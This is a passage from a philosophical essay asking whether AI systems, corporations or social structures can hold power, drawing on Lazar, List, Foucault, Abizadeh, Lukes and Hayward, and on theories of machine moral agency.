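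The example is consistent with Lazar's rough test, which describes when A very likely has power but doesn't imply that A lacks power in every other case. The example does count against his further claim that if designers or deployers effectively control a system, "they are the ones with power", at least if he means that they alone have it, because the officer and her sergeant both have power over the detainee. Effective control is a better guide to who else has power over B than to whether A has any. The purchasing agent could then have some power over suppliers even under a watchful manager, within whatever discretion the manager left it, though the manager would have more.

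Under this amendment, machine power is more common but less alarming. A system with some discretion and a competent supervisor is in much the same position as a junior clerk. The worrying systems are those that nobody can correct, and Lazar's third condition identifies them well, whether or not a system must meet it to have power.

### How much agency is enough

Engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) observes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook counts thermostats and aeroplanes as agents. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson tie agency to intention, which would exclude most current AI systems. If meeting the engineers' standard were enough, the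 locked thermostat would again be a candidate for holding power. But if power required agency in the philosophers' sense, Lazar's view might not hold for any existing system.

*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) discusses both traditions and argues against looking for a single threshold. On its view, agency comes in degrees and kinds, and a system can have a good deal of it in one domain and none in another. A self-driving car is skilled at moving through space but poor at dealing with people. For example, it may not account for pedestrians in Lisbon expecting a car to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through. Chatbots have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The paper calls some of them social agents because they respond to social norms and intervene in human relationships, for instance by manipulating someone in conversation or changing her options.

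They also show why it can be useful to say a machine decided something without blaming it. After a crash involving a car on autopilot, investigators need to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before they can say how far the driver or the software's developers are at fault. But degrees of agency don't determine who has power. Symons and Abumusab also discuss anti-lock brakes, which adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than the driver can notice. The brakes affect whether she lives, and she can't control them in time, but it would be odd to say they have power over her. List's test explains why, because an engineer can fully describe what the brakes do without mentioning choice.

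The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a more exact scheme. He describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to aim for certain states in many different situations and to maintain them when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy is the ability to act without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, to rely on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
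- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else as an intermediary.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that build on one another over time.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which on Dung's account may require reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or rejecting them.

A system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to be an agent. Dung says one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on some. None of the dimensions requires consciousness.

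Lazar's conditions seem to draw mostly on the first three. Substantial effect resembles efficacy, and freedom from another's control resembles autonomy. Dung says that a system whose behaviour is mostly built in remains to a significant extent under its designer's control. Planning would make a system more powerful but seems unnecessary, since an official who never thinks beyond the form in front of him still has power over applicants. Intentionality in Dung's demanding sense also seems unnecessary, since many officials never reflect on their reasons.

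The match is not perfect, however. Dung holds that a chatbot without added tools lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and can only return text. Lazar thinks chatbots clearly have power. A royal physician who speaks only when the king asks, and never touches the medicine herself, can have great power over a king who always takes her advice. Dung's account of efficacy treats the person who acts on the text as an intermediary between the system and the world, but when power works through beliefs, that person is the one subject to it. Lazar therefore has the stronger position on power, though Dung may still be right about agency. List adds that a system that acts only when prompted could make real choices between long periods of dormancy, like a hibernating animal.

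### The comparison with corporations

Most people accept that corporations have power, even though no corporation is conscious. Lazar thinks a company like Meta can hold power, and Lukes attributes social power to collective agents, though he denies it to machines. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that corporations and AI systems are agents for much the same reasons.

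List argues that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on both. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and aims to them, and List thinks they couldn't explain it otherwise. If a good explanation requires a property, he argues, we have provisional grounds for believing that the property is real. So firms and states provisionally count as agents, and sufficiently sophisticated AI systems do too.

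The standard is not very demanding. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems immediately qualify as agents under the definition List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose standard example is a simple robot. Meeting it is therefore little evidence of how much choice a machine has.

A sceptic might object that a corporation such as Meta has power only because it consists of people with wills of their own, who make its decisions and carry them out. List grants that people constitute a corporation, whereas they usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. But he draws the opposite conclusion, because a machine that can run with little or no human input is even more separate from particular people than a corporation is. He compares designers to parents, who help make their children who they are but don't normally answer for what those children do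 as adults. This comparison understates designers' responsibility, because designers, unlike parents, train what they create to meet a customer's specification and then put it into operation.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the differences between corporations and AI agents make corporate moral responsibility a poor model for AI. Their conclusion is about responsibility, which Lazar does not require for power, so it does not directly refute him. The comparison with corporations gives good reason to think that a power holder need not be conscious as a whole, but it can't show that a power holder could lack conscious members, because every corporation studied has had some.

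### Storms

Critics might say that Lazar's conditions are too broad. A hurricane affects people substantially, and nobody controls it. If a small difference in the air could have sent it out to sea, in one sense it could have done otherwise. But hardly anyone believes a hurricane has power over a town in the way that a mayor does.

On List's account of choice, a hurricane makes no choices, because the best explanation of it is physical and adding beliefs and goals would not help a forecaster. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Symons and Abumusab quote, has made a related point about tornadoes. Tornadoes operate without human help, but being out of human control is not evidence of agency. This matters for AI because people are tempted to see a will in any machine that does something its makers didn't expect.

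Dung's idea of goal-directedness suggests a practical way to tell the cases apart by putting an obstacle in the way. A hurricane does not change course to reach a town behind a mountain range, but the purchasing agent finds another cleaning company if its preferred one goes bankrupt. A thermostat also compensates when a tenant opens a window, so responses to obstacles distinguish machines from storms but not the purchasing agent from the thermostat. That requires List's stricter test, which reasonable people will apply differently to the systems in between.

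### What exactly holds the power

If a chatbot has power over the tenant who asks it about her dispute, it is still unclear what holds that power. The model is a very large file of numbers, which does nothing until a computer runs it. A company may run thousands of copies at once, and the copy that advises the tenant may last only as long as the conversation. The chatbot she uses also includes instructions from the company and perhaps a search tool. List says that free will, where a machine has it, belongs to the whole system and not to the physical device, just as a person has free will and her brain does not. This rules out the computer as the holder of power, but leaves open whether a thousand copies are one holder or a thousand.

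How much power an AI system has depends on whether we count one copy or all of them. One copy affects one tenant, but if all the copies lean slightly towards advising tenants to settle, together they could affect rents across a city. Lazar thinks that groups, which have an internal structure such as rules for making decisions, and aggregates, which have none, can both hold power. Copies that never communicate would form an aggregate, while copies that divide up work and exchange messages would be closer to a group and might pursue a goal together that no single copy was pursuing.

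Another possibility is that the holder is the system together with its firm. List suggests that the boundary between social and electronic agents may blur as organisations build technology into themselves. A bank whose managers, officers and software jointly decide on loans might be one agent with some electronic parts. On that description the software, like the credit department, has no power of its own. This is close to the instrument view, except that the software is now part of the agent that holds power.

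Replacing the part can help decide between these descriptions. Suppose the bank buys a different scoring model but keeps its thresholds and rules for officers. If refusals of self-employed people who have recently changed banks fall from 70% to 30%, the old model, not the rest of the bank, made the difference of 40 percentage points. If they stay at 70%, the cause is the bank's rules or its officers. This shows where the effect comes from, but whether that source holds power still depends on whether it could have done otherwise.

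The replacement may also show that the power hardly depends on the particular model. Companies often retire models, and the next one takes over the same customers, budget and place in the officer's routine. If applicants depend on the new model as much as they did on the old one, much of the power seems to come with the position.

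## The view that power lies in structures, with no single holder

Some social theorists think power often comes from an arrangement of positions, and that it is a mistake to look for the person or machine that holds it. This would explain why a new model at the bank can inherit the old one's power.

The structural view is most persuasive where nobody has made a decision yet. Suppose a hairdresser hopes to buy a flat in two years. She reads that lenders' software marks people down for using most of their credit limit or having irregular earnings, so she keeps her card balance low and turns down a chance to rent a chair in a salon and work for herself. She has not applied for a loan, so neither a loan officer nor the software has assessed her.

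Dahl's formula shows why it is hard to say who has power over her. Suppose forty lenders use similar scores, and the chance that she keeps her balance low all year is 80%. If one lender stopped scoring, she would be just as careful, because the other thirty-nine would still do it. If all forty stopped, the chance would fall to 20%. For any one lender, then,

M = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

and for all forty together,

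M = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

On these invented figures, scoring greatly changes what she does, yet no single lender has any power over her in this respect. The forty lenders have also never met to agree on anything.

### Foucault on norms and self-discipline

The French philosopher Michel Foucault is the best-known critic of the search for a power holder. According to Bahrami (2025), he described power as omnipresent because it comes from everywhere. He therefore gave less weight to a ruling class that exerts it. He saw power as existing in the relations between people and in ordinary practices such as examining, recording and comparing them, rather than as a possession that one party has and another lacks.

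His most famous example is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see whether he is there. They behave as if he were always watching, in effect guarding themselves, so it hardly matters who is in the tower or whether it is empty.

The hairdresser may likewise check her own score every month and correct whatever lowers it. The score also gives her a norm of the good borrower to measure herself against, and in time she may come to think that self-employment is irresponsible. Foucault also connected power with knowledge, since relations of power influence what a society accepts as true. Once lenders treat the score as a fact about her reliability, they give less weight to her own explanation of why her earnings vary.

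This resembles Lukes's third dimension of power, the shaping of beliefs and desires, except that Lukes attributes the power to some agent and Foucault does not need to. An article on systems such as ChatGPT, whose abstract Foucault News (2025) published, extends Foucault's approach to AI. It argues that these systems quietly shape behaviour and determine what counts as true or relevant, while seeming neutral and efficient. This is an interpretation of what chatbots do, and measuring how much they change people's conduct would require experiments.

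### What a social structure is

If no one person has power over the hairdresser, the philosopher Sally Haslanger's work on social structures gives a more definite idea of what does. Drawing on it, Lazar describes structures as, roughly, networks of roles, relationships, incentives, norms, and widely shared beliefs and desires. Different people can fill the roles at different times. Structures generally emerge from what many people do over the years, and they make certain outcomes more likely for people who fit certain descriptions.

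A credit market fits this definition well. It has the roles of borrower, lender and loan officer, a shared belief that steady earnings show good character, and incentives to keep using credit scores even if nobody likes them much, because a lender that ignored scores might attract the applicants all the others had turned down. Self-employed people may still struggle to borrow after loan officers retire and banks replace their models.

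*Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024), which discusses how algorithms govern social relations, mentions language as another example. The available words make some intentions hard to express, and no speaker can change the language alone. On this view, scoring software is one part of a structure and does not hold the power itself, just as a dictionary does not hold the power of language. The software turns the belief about steady earnings into a number and applies it to everyone.

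### Coeckelbergh's relational account and its critics

In the chapter on power in *The Political Philosophy of AI*, Coeckelbergh uses Marx to examine AI as a tool of capitalism, and Foucault to examine how people discipline themselves through data. A machine can therefore help turn people into a certain kind of subject, such as the careful borrower, whether or not it is an agent.

Coeckelbergh had earlier taken a relational approach to the question of which beings deserve moral concern. Philosophers usually answer it by naming a property, such as the ability to feel. In 2010 he argued that nobody has justified any such property as the criterion, and that moral concern depends on how a being appears to us in a particular social setting. If power is relational in the same way, we cannot tell whether the scoring system has any by studying its inner workings.

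The philosophers Tollon and Naidoo accept much of this approach but think appearances are a poor basis for it. They love printed books and think people should treat them with care, but they don't conclude that books have moral status. Appearances can also conceal control, as when one partner in a marriage quietly dominates the other. Tollon and Naidoo mainly object that Coeckelbergh treats power as something institutions impose on social relations from above. They argue that power has shaped those relations, and people's sense of what is morally possible, from the start. Enslaved people in the sixteenth century had every characteristic that any theory of moral status could require, yet law and politics supported treating them as property.

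Technology can also shape what seems possible. In Tollon and Naidoo's example, drones put no pilot at risk, so generals can consider missions that they would once have ruled out.

Tollon and Naidoo also want to distinguish which relations are wrong, which calling every relation one of power does not do. Combining ideas from Foucault and the political theorist Hannah Arendt, they define power as an attempt to control people who could still resist. If someone can no longer resist, Tollon and Naidoo call the relation violence, even without physical force. The hairdresser is subject to power, since she could give up on buying a flat and rent the chair. Someone who will lose her home without a loan, and can't challenge the score, is closer to being subject to violence in this sense.

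The distinction is useful for judging relations, but it fits poorly with the idea that power has no holder. An attempt to control requires someone to make it, and none of the forty lenders was trying to keep a hairdresser from renting a chair. The distinction also implies, strangely, that power disappears once control is complete, which is when Dahl's M reaches its maximum.

### Power without acting

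Theories that attribute power to agents have trouble with the hairdresser because no agent has done anything to her. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh offers a theory that can account for her case in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025). He first rejects Dahl's assumption that A has power only if B would have acted differently without A. He imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot. Any two of them could do it, so the victim would still have died if any one of them had not pushed. Yet each is a partial cause of the death, because he and one other assassin would have been enough, while that other assassin alone would not.

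The same reasoning applies to the lenders. Suppose the hairdresser would be just as careful as long as at least twenty lenders used scores. Each lender then belongs to many groups of exactly twenty, which would be large enough to have this effect but too small if that lender left. Each lender therefore has a small share in a joint power, even though its own M is 0.

Abizadeh then argues that people can have power without doing anything. The henchmen of a mafia godfather know his aims so well that they kill a troublesome police officer before he has even heard of the investigation. They may act out of fear of his revenge, but they need not. In another version, the godfather is old, bedridden and unable to punish anyone, and his men serve him because they can't imagine any other life. Abizadeh calls this "elicitory" power, because the godfather elicits the outcome without bringing it about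 by intentional action. The power is structural when it comes from the holder's social position. For example, a government keeps corporate taxes low because it knows a giant corporation would otherwise leave, even if the owner has never threatened to.

Many people benefit from what others do without having power over them. He distinguishes the two by asking whether the outcomes would change if the beneficiary's preferences did. A homeowner whose neighbour happens to splash water on his dry garden is merely lucky. So is someone who enjoys clean water from a system that needs no maintenance, since the taps would still give water if she came to prefer kombucha.

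The forty lenders pass this test. If they came to prefer borrowers with several credit cards, the hairdresser would probably get more cards. They have power over her before she applies, and would have it even if they had never thought about people two years away from applying. Lenders also act, by installing software and publishing advice on how to improve a score. A lender that publishes such advice to change people's habits is exercising power in the ordinary way. Abizadeh's account also explains the part of the hairdresser's caution that doesn't result from anything the lenders intended.

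Abizadeh goes further and claims that someone can have power over an outcome without helping to cause it. One of his examples is a small business owner who can't move away because of family responsibilities. The owner benefits when the government keeps taxes low for fear that hundreds of other small firms will leave. Abizadeh says the owner has power because his position gives him much the same preferences as the other owners. If they all came to want better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, the government would provide those, and he would get his way again. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls benefits of this kind "systematic luck", which seems a better description, since the government wouldn't change its policy if this owner alone changed his mind. Abizadeh's account of the hairdresser does not depend on this case, because the lenders' preferences do help to cause her caution.

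Abizadeh does not discuss AI, but his definition shows what an artificial holder of power would need. He defines power as the capacity to obtain what one might want, so the holder must be an intentional agent with preferences. He sets aside the broader sense in which any object that causes change has power. On any ordinary view, the scoring system does not meet this requirement. The hairdresser's behaviour varies with what the model rewards, much as the henchmen's varies with what the godfather wants, but the model does not want her to keep a low balance.

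The AI purchasing agent is a better candidate. Suppose cleaning companies learn that it favours fast replies, and they hire night staff before it has considered any of them. If it has goals by List's test, it may also have preferences, and the companies would be responding to those preferences. It would then have power over companies it has never dealt with. Abizadeh's account does not rule out machines, but it requires them to have preferences, which a system could lack even if nobody controlled it.

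Abizadeh still thinks that agents hold the power he describes. He explicitly distinguishes it from the power of structures themselves, which he does not examine. His theory explains how a structure gives lenders power over the hairdresser, but it does not satisfy a structuralist who thinks that no agent need have power over her.

### Whether a structure can dominate

Political theorists known as radical republicans make this stronger claim. Most republicans, including Philip Pettit, think that only agents can dominate. Frank Lovett defends this position with an imaginary island where a few masters rule many slaves. If the masters repent and sail away, the former slaves may still be hungry, but Lovett thinks nobody dominates them any more.

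Alex Gourevitch, one of the radicals, replies that a slave in ancient Rome had more than one master. Many other people upheld the laws and customs that kept him a slave, and they would still have been there if his owner had repented. Gourevitch sees a similar pattern in labour markets. If a small group owns all the land and businesses, everyone else can leave any particular employer but has to work for one of them.

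Radical republicans make the same argument about digital platforms. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so a user who leaves for an almost empty rival loses most of that usefulness. Governments can become dependent too. Many European governments relied on infrastructure from Google and Apple for their COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Habit adds to the dependence, because people who have accepted hundreds of cookie notices may stop thinking of accepting as a choice. Rights to leave or to refuse consent therefore seem inadequate to the radicals, who would rather change both the economic conditions that favour a few large firms and the way society governs the technology.

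The right to leave does little for the hairdresser either, because the forty lenders she can choose among all use similar scores. By the republican definition, she seems to be dominated, and no lender could free her by promising to treat her kindly.

Platforms are a less convincing example of domination without a dominator than credit scoring by forty competing lenders with no common plan, because a few firms own the platforms and can change them. Lazar points out that Mark Zuckerberg could change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts, whereas no one could change a language that way. Even the radicals' account of habit often includes someone in charge. Michael Thompson, who calls this kind of influence "constitutive domination", says it involves a select group shaping a society's norms in its own interest. That group would be an agent, or at least a collection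 of agents.

### Acting on forecasts

AI may also change power by letting organisations act before a dispute or decision arises. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose that this adds a fourth face of power to Lukes's three. In their account, AI systems find patterns in data, forecast what is likely to happen and recommend what to do. This gives "anticipatory influence" over the information and options that people have. This influence becomes "pre-emptive power" when a system can also act on its forecasts, alone or with people, before the event occurs.

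Suppose a bank's software predicts that the hairdresser will become self-employed. It lowers her credit limit and stops showing her mortgage offers. She never applies for a mortgage, so she has no refusal to contest. Lukes's second dimension, control of the agenda, already covers this. The new element is that the software can do this continuously and separately for each customer, and nobody at the bank has to know that anything was kept off the agenda. This changes agenda control in an important way, but it is not clearly another kind of power.

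Tumin and Edelmann say that pre-emptive power belongs to combinations of data, software, human routines and rules, not to technology alone. They argue that it is no longer enough to ask who decided, and that people should also ask who set the system's objectives, chose its data, fixed the thresholds for intervening and designed the means of overriding it. These are good questions to put to the bank, but most of the answers would be the names of people or departments. Tumin and Edelmann also write that power increasingly belongs to those who can see and coordinate ahead of everyone else. Their proposal therefore supports the instrument view about as much as the structural one. It is an issues paper for discussion and does not test whether any organisation has the power they describe.

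### Lazar's reply

Lazar accepts that structures can affect people in ways that would count as power if they resulted from one person's decision, and that ordinary language allows us to speak of the power of structures. He does not claim to settle the matter, but he prefers to keep "power" for a relation between agents. In his view, structures shape that relation by giving some people power over others, as American law and policing give white people power over Black people, but agents ultimately exercise all of that power. He also argues that no other concept can describe the relation in which one agent has power over another, whereas concepts such as the distribution of opportunities can describe what structures do to people's prospects.

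In his lecture, Lazar adds a practical reason. Critics of structural power have trouble saying who should change a structure, or how, because structures mostly result from the uncoordinated behaviour of many people. He has the same complaint about Foucault, who identifies many forms of power that we can infer are undesirable but says little about why they are bad or what anyone should do about them. Algorithms can be as pervasive as structures, but someone can adjust them quickly and precisely, so it makes sense to demand that someone do so.

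A structuralist can answer that the vocabulary of opportunities covers the hairdresser's chance of getting a mortgage but leaves out her behavior, which is the most striking part of her case. She keeps her balance low and gives up a job she wanted. Dahl's original idea of power was getting someone to do what she would not otherwise do. If that description fits her case whether one lender or forty are responsible, it seems arbitrary to call it power in one case and distribution in the other.

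Lazar's treatment of machines strengthens this answer. His case for machine power also starts from effects that would count as power if a person caused them, yet he does not draw the same conclusion about structures. He therefore needs a difference between machines and structures, and agency is the obvious one. The purchasing agent has something like a goal and can choose between two companies, while a credit market has no goals and makes no choices. This distinction is reasonable, but relying on it assumes that power requires an agent, which the structuralist denies.

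The practical argument is weaker as a reply to structuralists. A structure may have power even if it is hard to say who should answer for it. Clarissa Hayward and Lukes have debated how closely power and responsibility go together. Lazar could say instead that the forty lenders hold the power jointly, since he allows that aggregates can hold it. But his rough test for power is whether A could do otherwise. Any one lender could stop scoring without changing anything for the hairdresser. A great deal would change if all forty stopped at once, but they have no way of deciding to do so together.

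### The applicant and the hairdresser

The agent-based views explain differences that a structure cannot. Suppose a bank raises its rejection threshold on a Tuesday, and an applicant it would have turned down on Monday gets his loan. The roles, norms and incentives of the credit market were the same on both days, so they can't explain why he was approved. They also can't explain why one bank's model learned to reject self-employed people who had recently changed banks while its competitor's model did not. To explain that, an investigator has to look at the particular model, its training data and the people who failed to check it.

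The structural view explains the hairdresser's case better. It shows why she changed her behaviour before anyone had considered her, and why she would not have changed it back if the nearest bank had switched off its software. Abizadeh can explain much of this by saying that each lender holds a share of the power, but he still needs the structure to explain why the lenders want similar borrowers and why none of them can easily stop.

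The two people also need different remedies. The applicant whom a model rejects because of an odd pattern in its data needs someone at that bank to find and correct the pattern. That would not help the hairdresser, who would need a remedy that applied to all forty lenders, such as a law against marking people down for being self-employed.

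## Whether holding power requires moral agency

Only legislators could pass the law that would help the hairdresser, but they did nothing to make her cautious. Whether they still have power over her depends on how closely power and responsibility are connected. A short argument against artificial power also depends on this connection. According to this argument, machines are not moral agents, so they can't be responsible for what they do, and therefore they hold no power, or at least none that matters morally. The argument sounds like common sense, and some well-known political theory seems to support it.

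### Power as a way of assigning responsibility

The political theorist William Connolly, in *The Terms of Political Discourse*, treats power and responsibility as connected concepts. Someone who says that A has power over B normally also suggests that A has to answer for what happens to B. Lukes (1974), in *Power*, similarly writes that the point of locating power is to fix responsibility for the consequences of what agents do or fail to do. In the book's second edition, he quotes Terence Ball, who says that calling someone powerful means assigning responsibility to "a human agent or agency" for outcomes that affect other people's interests.

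Lukes understands responsibility broadly, which makes the view easier to accept. Agents can be responsible for effects they never intended, and for doing nothing. His main example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and Black people in American cities. A landlord who refuses to rent to Black tenants has power over them. So does a city official who could do something about the shortage but makes the same routine decisions every year without seeing a problem. Such a shortage has many causes, and Lukes thinks we have to choose which to concentrate on. He would have us look for agents who could have made a difference by acting differently.

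This gives defenders of the instrument view a better answer to the problem of systems that learn. Lukes can say that the bank's managers had power over the self-employed applicants its retrained model rejected if they could have found and corrected the pattern, even though nobody intended those rejections.

### The dispute between Hayward and Lukes

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes leaves out too much. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008) sets out their disagreement as a dialogue. They agree that structures shape what people do without determining it, and both study power in order to criticise domination.

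Hayward returns to the housing example. During the twentieth century, industry and white middle-class families moved out of older American cities. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans arrived from the rural South and needed homes. Nobody coordinated these moves, and most people would not blame a family for moving to the suburbs. But government policy had encouraged the moves. The Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans for white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans.

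Hayward concedes that Lukes's approach works reasonably well for those years, because identifiable officials wrote and ran the policy. By 2008 no American agency discriminated in mortgage lending. But the policy had left homeowners with property values to protect and suburbs with control over their own land, and people pursuing those interests kept producing racial inequality. A suburban official who blocks new flats is under pressure from voters who already live there, and the people who would need to rent the flats cannot vote there. Hayward would count such constraints as power whenever they are serious, unequal and open to remedy, even if nobody is at fault.

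Lukes replies that people can study and change such constraints without calling them power. He also worries that powerful people will escape responsibility by blaming "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending food, water and a rescue team. Evans and Rumsfeld faced different rules, but the contrast supports Lukes's point that deciding where structure ends and power begins takes judgement, and that officials may have reasons to misjudge it.

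Lukes and Hayward end up closer together than they started. Lukes accepts that people who can help remedy a constraint are to that extent responsible, and so powerful, even if they had no part in causing it. By that standard, the legislators do have power over the hairdresser. Hayward, following the philosopher Iris Young, says that people who jointly produce an injustice share a political responsibility to change it, even when none of them is to blame. *Agency and structure* (2008) goes further in reconciling the two views, arguing that agent-based and structural accounts can both be true, and that the choice between them depends on what one is asking and how one wants to assign responsibility.

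The dialogue ends with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver says that he has orders from the bank, that the bank has orders from the East, and that maybe there's nobody to shoot.

Machines could leave someone worse off than the farmer if, for example, no living person could stop the dead legislator's automata. Lukes would find no responsible agent, and therefore no power. Hayward's broader concept covers constraints that people could remedy, and nobody could remedy this one, although she could say that people might have prevented it. It would then be doubtful whether the people most helpless against the automata were subject to power. This strange result is a reason to question whether responsibility should decide who has power.

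### Morriss's three purposes

The political theorist Peter Morriss asked what we need a concept of power for, and answered that we talk about power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes. Lukes says he could find no other author who had addressed the question.

For practical purposes, we need to know what others can do to us or for us. Morriss cites Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. An officer deciding whom to bribe does not need to know who would deserve blame for the result. Similarly, the two cleaning companies that want a year's work from the AI purchasing agent need to know that the software picks the winner and favours fast replies. Whether it is a moral agent makes no difference to how they should bid.

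For moral purposes, we want to know whom to praise and blame. Morriss thinks the connection with power is "essentially negative", because people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. Someone who was in another city at the time could not have committed the burglary. If R stands for "A is responsible for the outcome" and P for "A had power over the outcome", the principle behind an alibi is

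R → P, which is equivalent to not-P → not-R

The short argument against artificial power goes in the other direction, inferring a lack of power from a lack of responsibility. This requires the premise that power implies responsibility (P → R), which alibis don't support. A two-year-old who drops her father's car keys down a drain could have kept hold of them, but nobody holds her responsible.

For evaluative purposes, we judge whole societies by how far their citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. Morriss thinks a society can fail in either respect without anyone having intended or foreseen it, so a radical critic should evaluate the society without assigning blame.

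Lukes accepts Morriss's list but denies that the purposes are so separate. He agrees that it is a fallacy, which he calls paranoid, to assume that whenever people lack power the powerful must have arranged it. But often the powerful did arrange it, and Lukes suggests that we call powerlessness an injustice rather than bad luck because we believe someone could have reduced it. This is a good point about social criticism, but it does not bear on the practical purpose. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, later argued that Lukes could rescue his position by realising that he was not using a concept of power at all. Arn starts from a theory of responsibility in which power is the most important element apart from causing harm. If that is right, we have to know who holds power before we can say who is responsible, so we can't use responsibility to identify who holds it.

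### Kinds of ethical machine

The argument against artificial power also assumes that machines are not moral agents. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) describes the standard philosophical conception of moral agents as beings who can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, who are expected to behave morally, and who are responsible for what they do. Only rational adults meet this standard, which excludes young children and animals as well as machines.

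Some philosophers prefer finer distinctions. James Moor, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, from 2006, described four kinds of ethical machine:

- Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has good or bad effects. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar.
- Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that reliably pays out the right amount.
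- Explicit ethical agents represent moral considerations and reason with them, somewhat as a chess program represents the board and works out a move.
- Full ethical agents make moral judgements and can justify them, and we usually credit them with consciousness, intentionality and free will. Ordinary adults are the model, and Moor left open whether a machine could ever join them.

In Moor's classification, the bank's scoring system is an ethical-impact agent, and it becomes an implicit ethical agent if its engineers make it ignore applicants' religion. An agent's place in this classification does not show how much power it has. A scoring system with no representation of right and wrong can affect applicants in four hundred branches, and an explicit ethical agent in a university laboratory may affect nobody.

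Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders deliberately set a lower standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer is attending to. On their view, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has mental states. This view relies on separating accountability from responsibility. A rescue dog can be the source of a good deed without having the intentions that responsibility requires. Likewise, a program can be accountable for harm, meaning that it is the source of the harm and that it is appropriate to modify, disconnect or delete it.

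On this account, the bank's model, which is retrained nightly, may already be a moral agent. But mechanics also modify and disconnect faulty brakes, and they don't need the concept of moral agency to do so. Brey proposes the more modest term "moral factor" for anything in a social or material arrangement that has moral implications, whether it is a person, an animal or an artefact. A network that gives extra bandwidth to users at random is less just than one that treats them equally, and an engineer can say so without calling either network an agent. Brey judges such concepts by their usefulness, and he thinks calling artefacts moral agents hides important differences between them and people. The word "accountable" carries some of this risk, because an applicant who hears that the bank has held its software accountable may reasonably expect an answer from someone.

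### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz, who warned against seeing agency in a tornado, has also given a widely discussed argument that algorithms are not moral agents. *Moral Zombies* (2021) adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires first-hand knowledge of pain. For an algorithm that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

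The step about pain looks too strong. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they could surely understand that operating without an anaesthetic is wrong. Véliz can reply that these people still feel grief, fear and disappointment, and that a machine would feel none of them. Her claim that valuing requires some kind of feeling is harder to refute, and most of the disagreement about machines is over that claim.

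Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler asks readers to imagine TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English, gets on with people and has an unknown physiology. Before deciding whether TJ is a moral agent, we would want to know which capacities moral agency requires and whether TJ has them. Intuitions about creatures like TJ vary so much that Semler thinks only a theory can settle the matter. The thesis defends a functionalist theory, which looks to what a being can do.

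Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent is a being to whom we can properly ascribe responsibility for its actions. Most theories don't distinguish the two, but a being could in principle do something wrong without being an appropriate target of blame. Machines of that sort would commit wrongs themselves rather than merely cause harm.

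According to Semler, no existing AI system is a moral agent of either sort. Semler considers large language models and systems that learn from rewards, and finds that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence required. The thesis was finished in January 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so this conclusion needs regular review. More importantly for power, Semler argues that existing systems are not agents at all, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. Semler thinks this is true both on theories that attribute mental states to whatever we can best interpret as having them and on theories that attribute them based on inner representations.

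Lazar thinks that only agents ultimately exercise power, so if Semler is right, current systems don't hold any, whether or not power also requires moral agency. Whether the purchasing agent holds power therefore depends on whether List's case for machine agency is better than Semler's case against it. Critics of artificial power would find it easier to question whether AI systems are agents at all than to begin with moral agency, because that argument takes fewer steps.

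### Motives that someone else designed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that a robot would not be morally responsible even if it had every capacity a moral agent needs. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. On this theory, if someone secretly implants new values in a person, the actions that follow from those values are not fully her own, however carefully she reasons. A robot's basic values all come from its engineers, so its actions would not be fully its own either.

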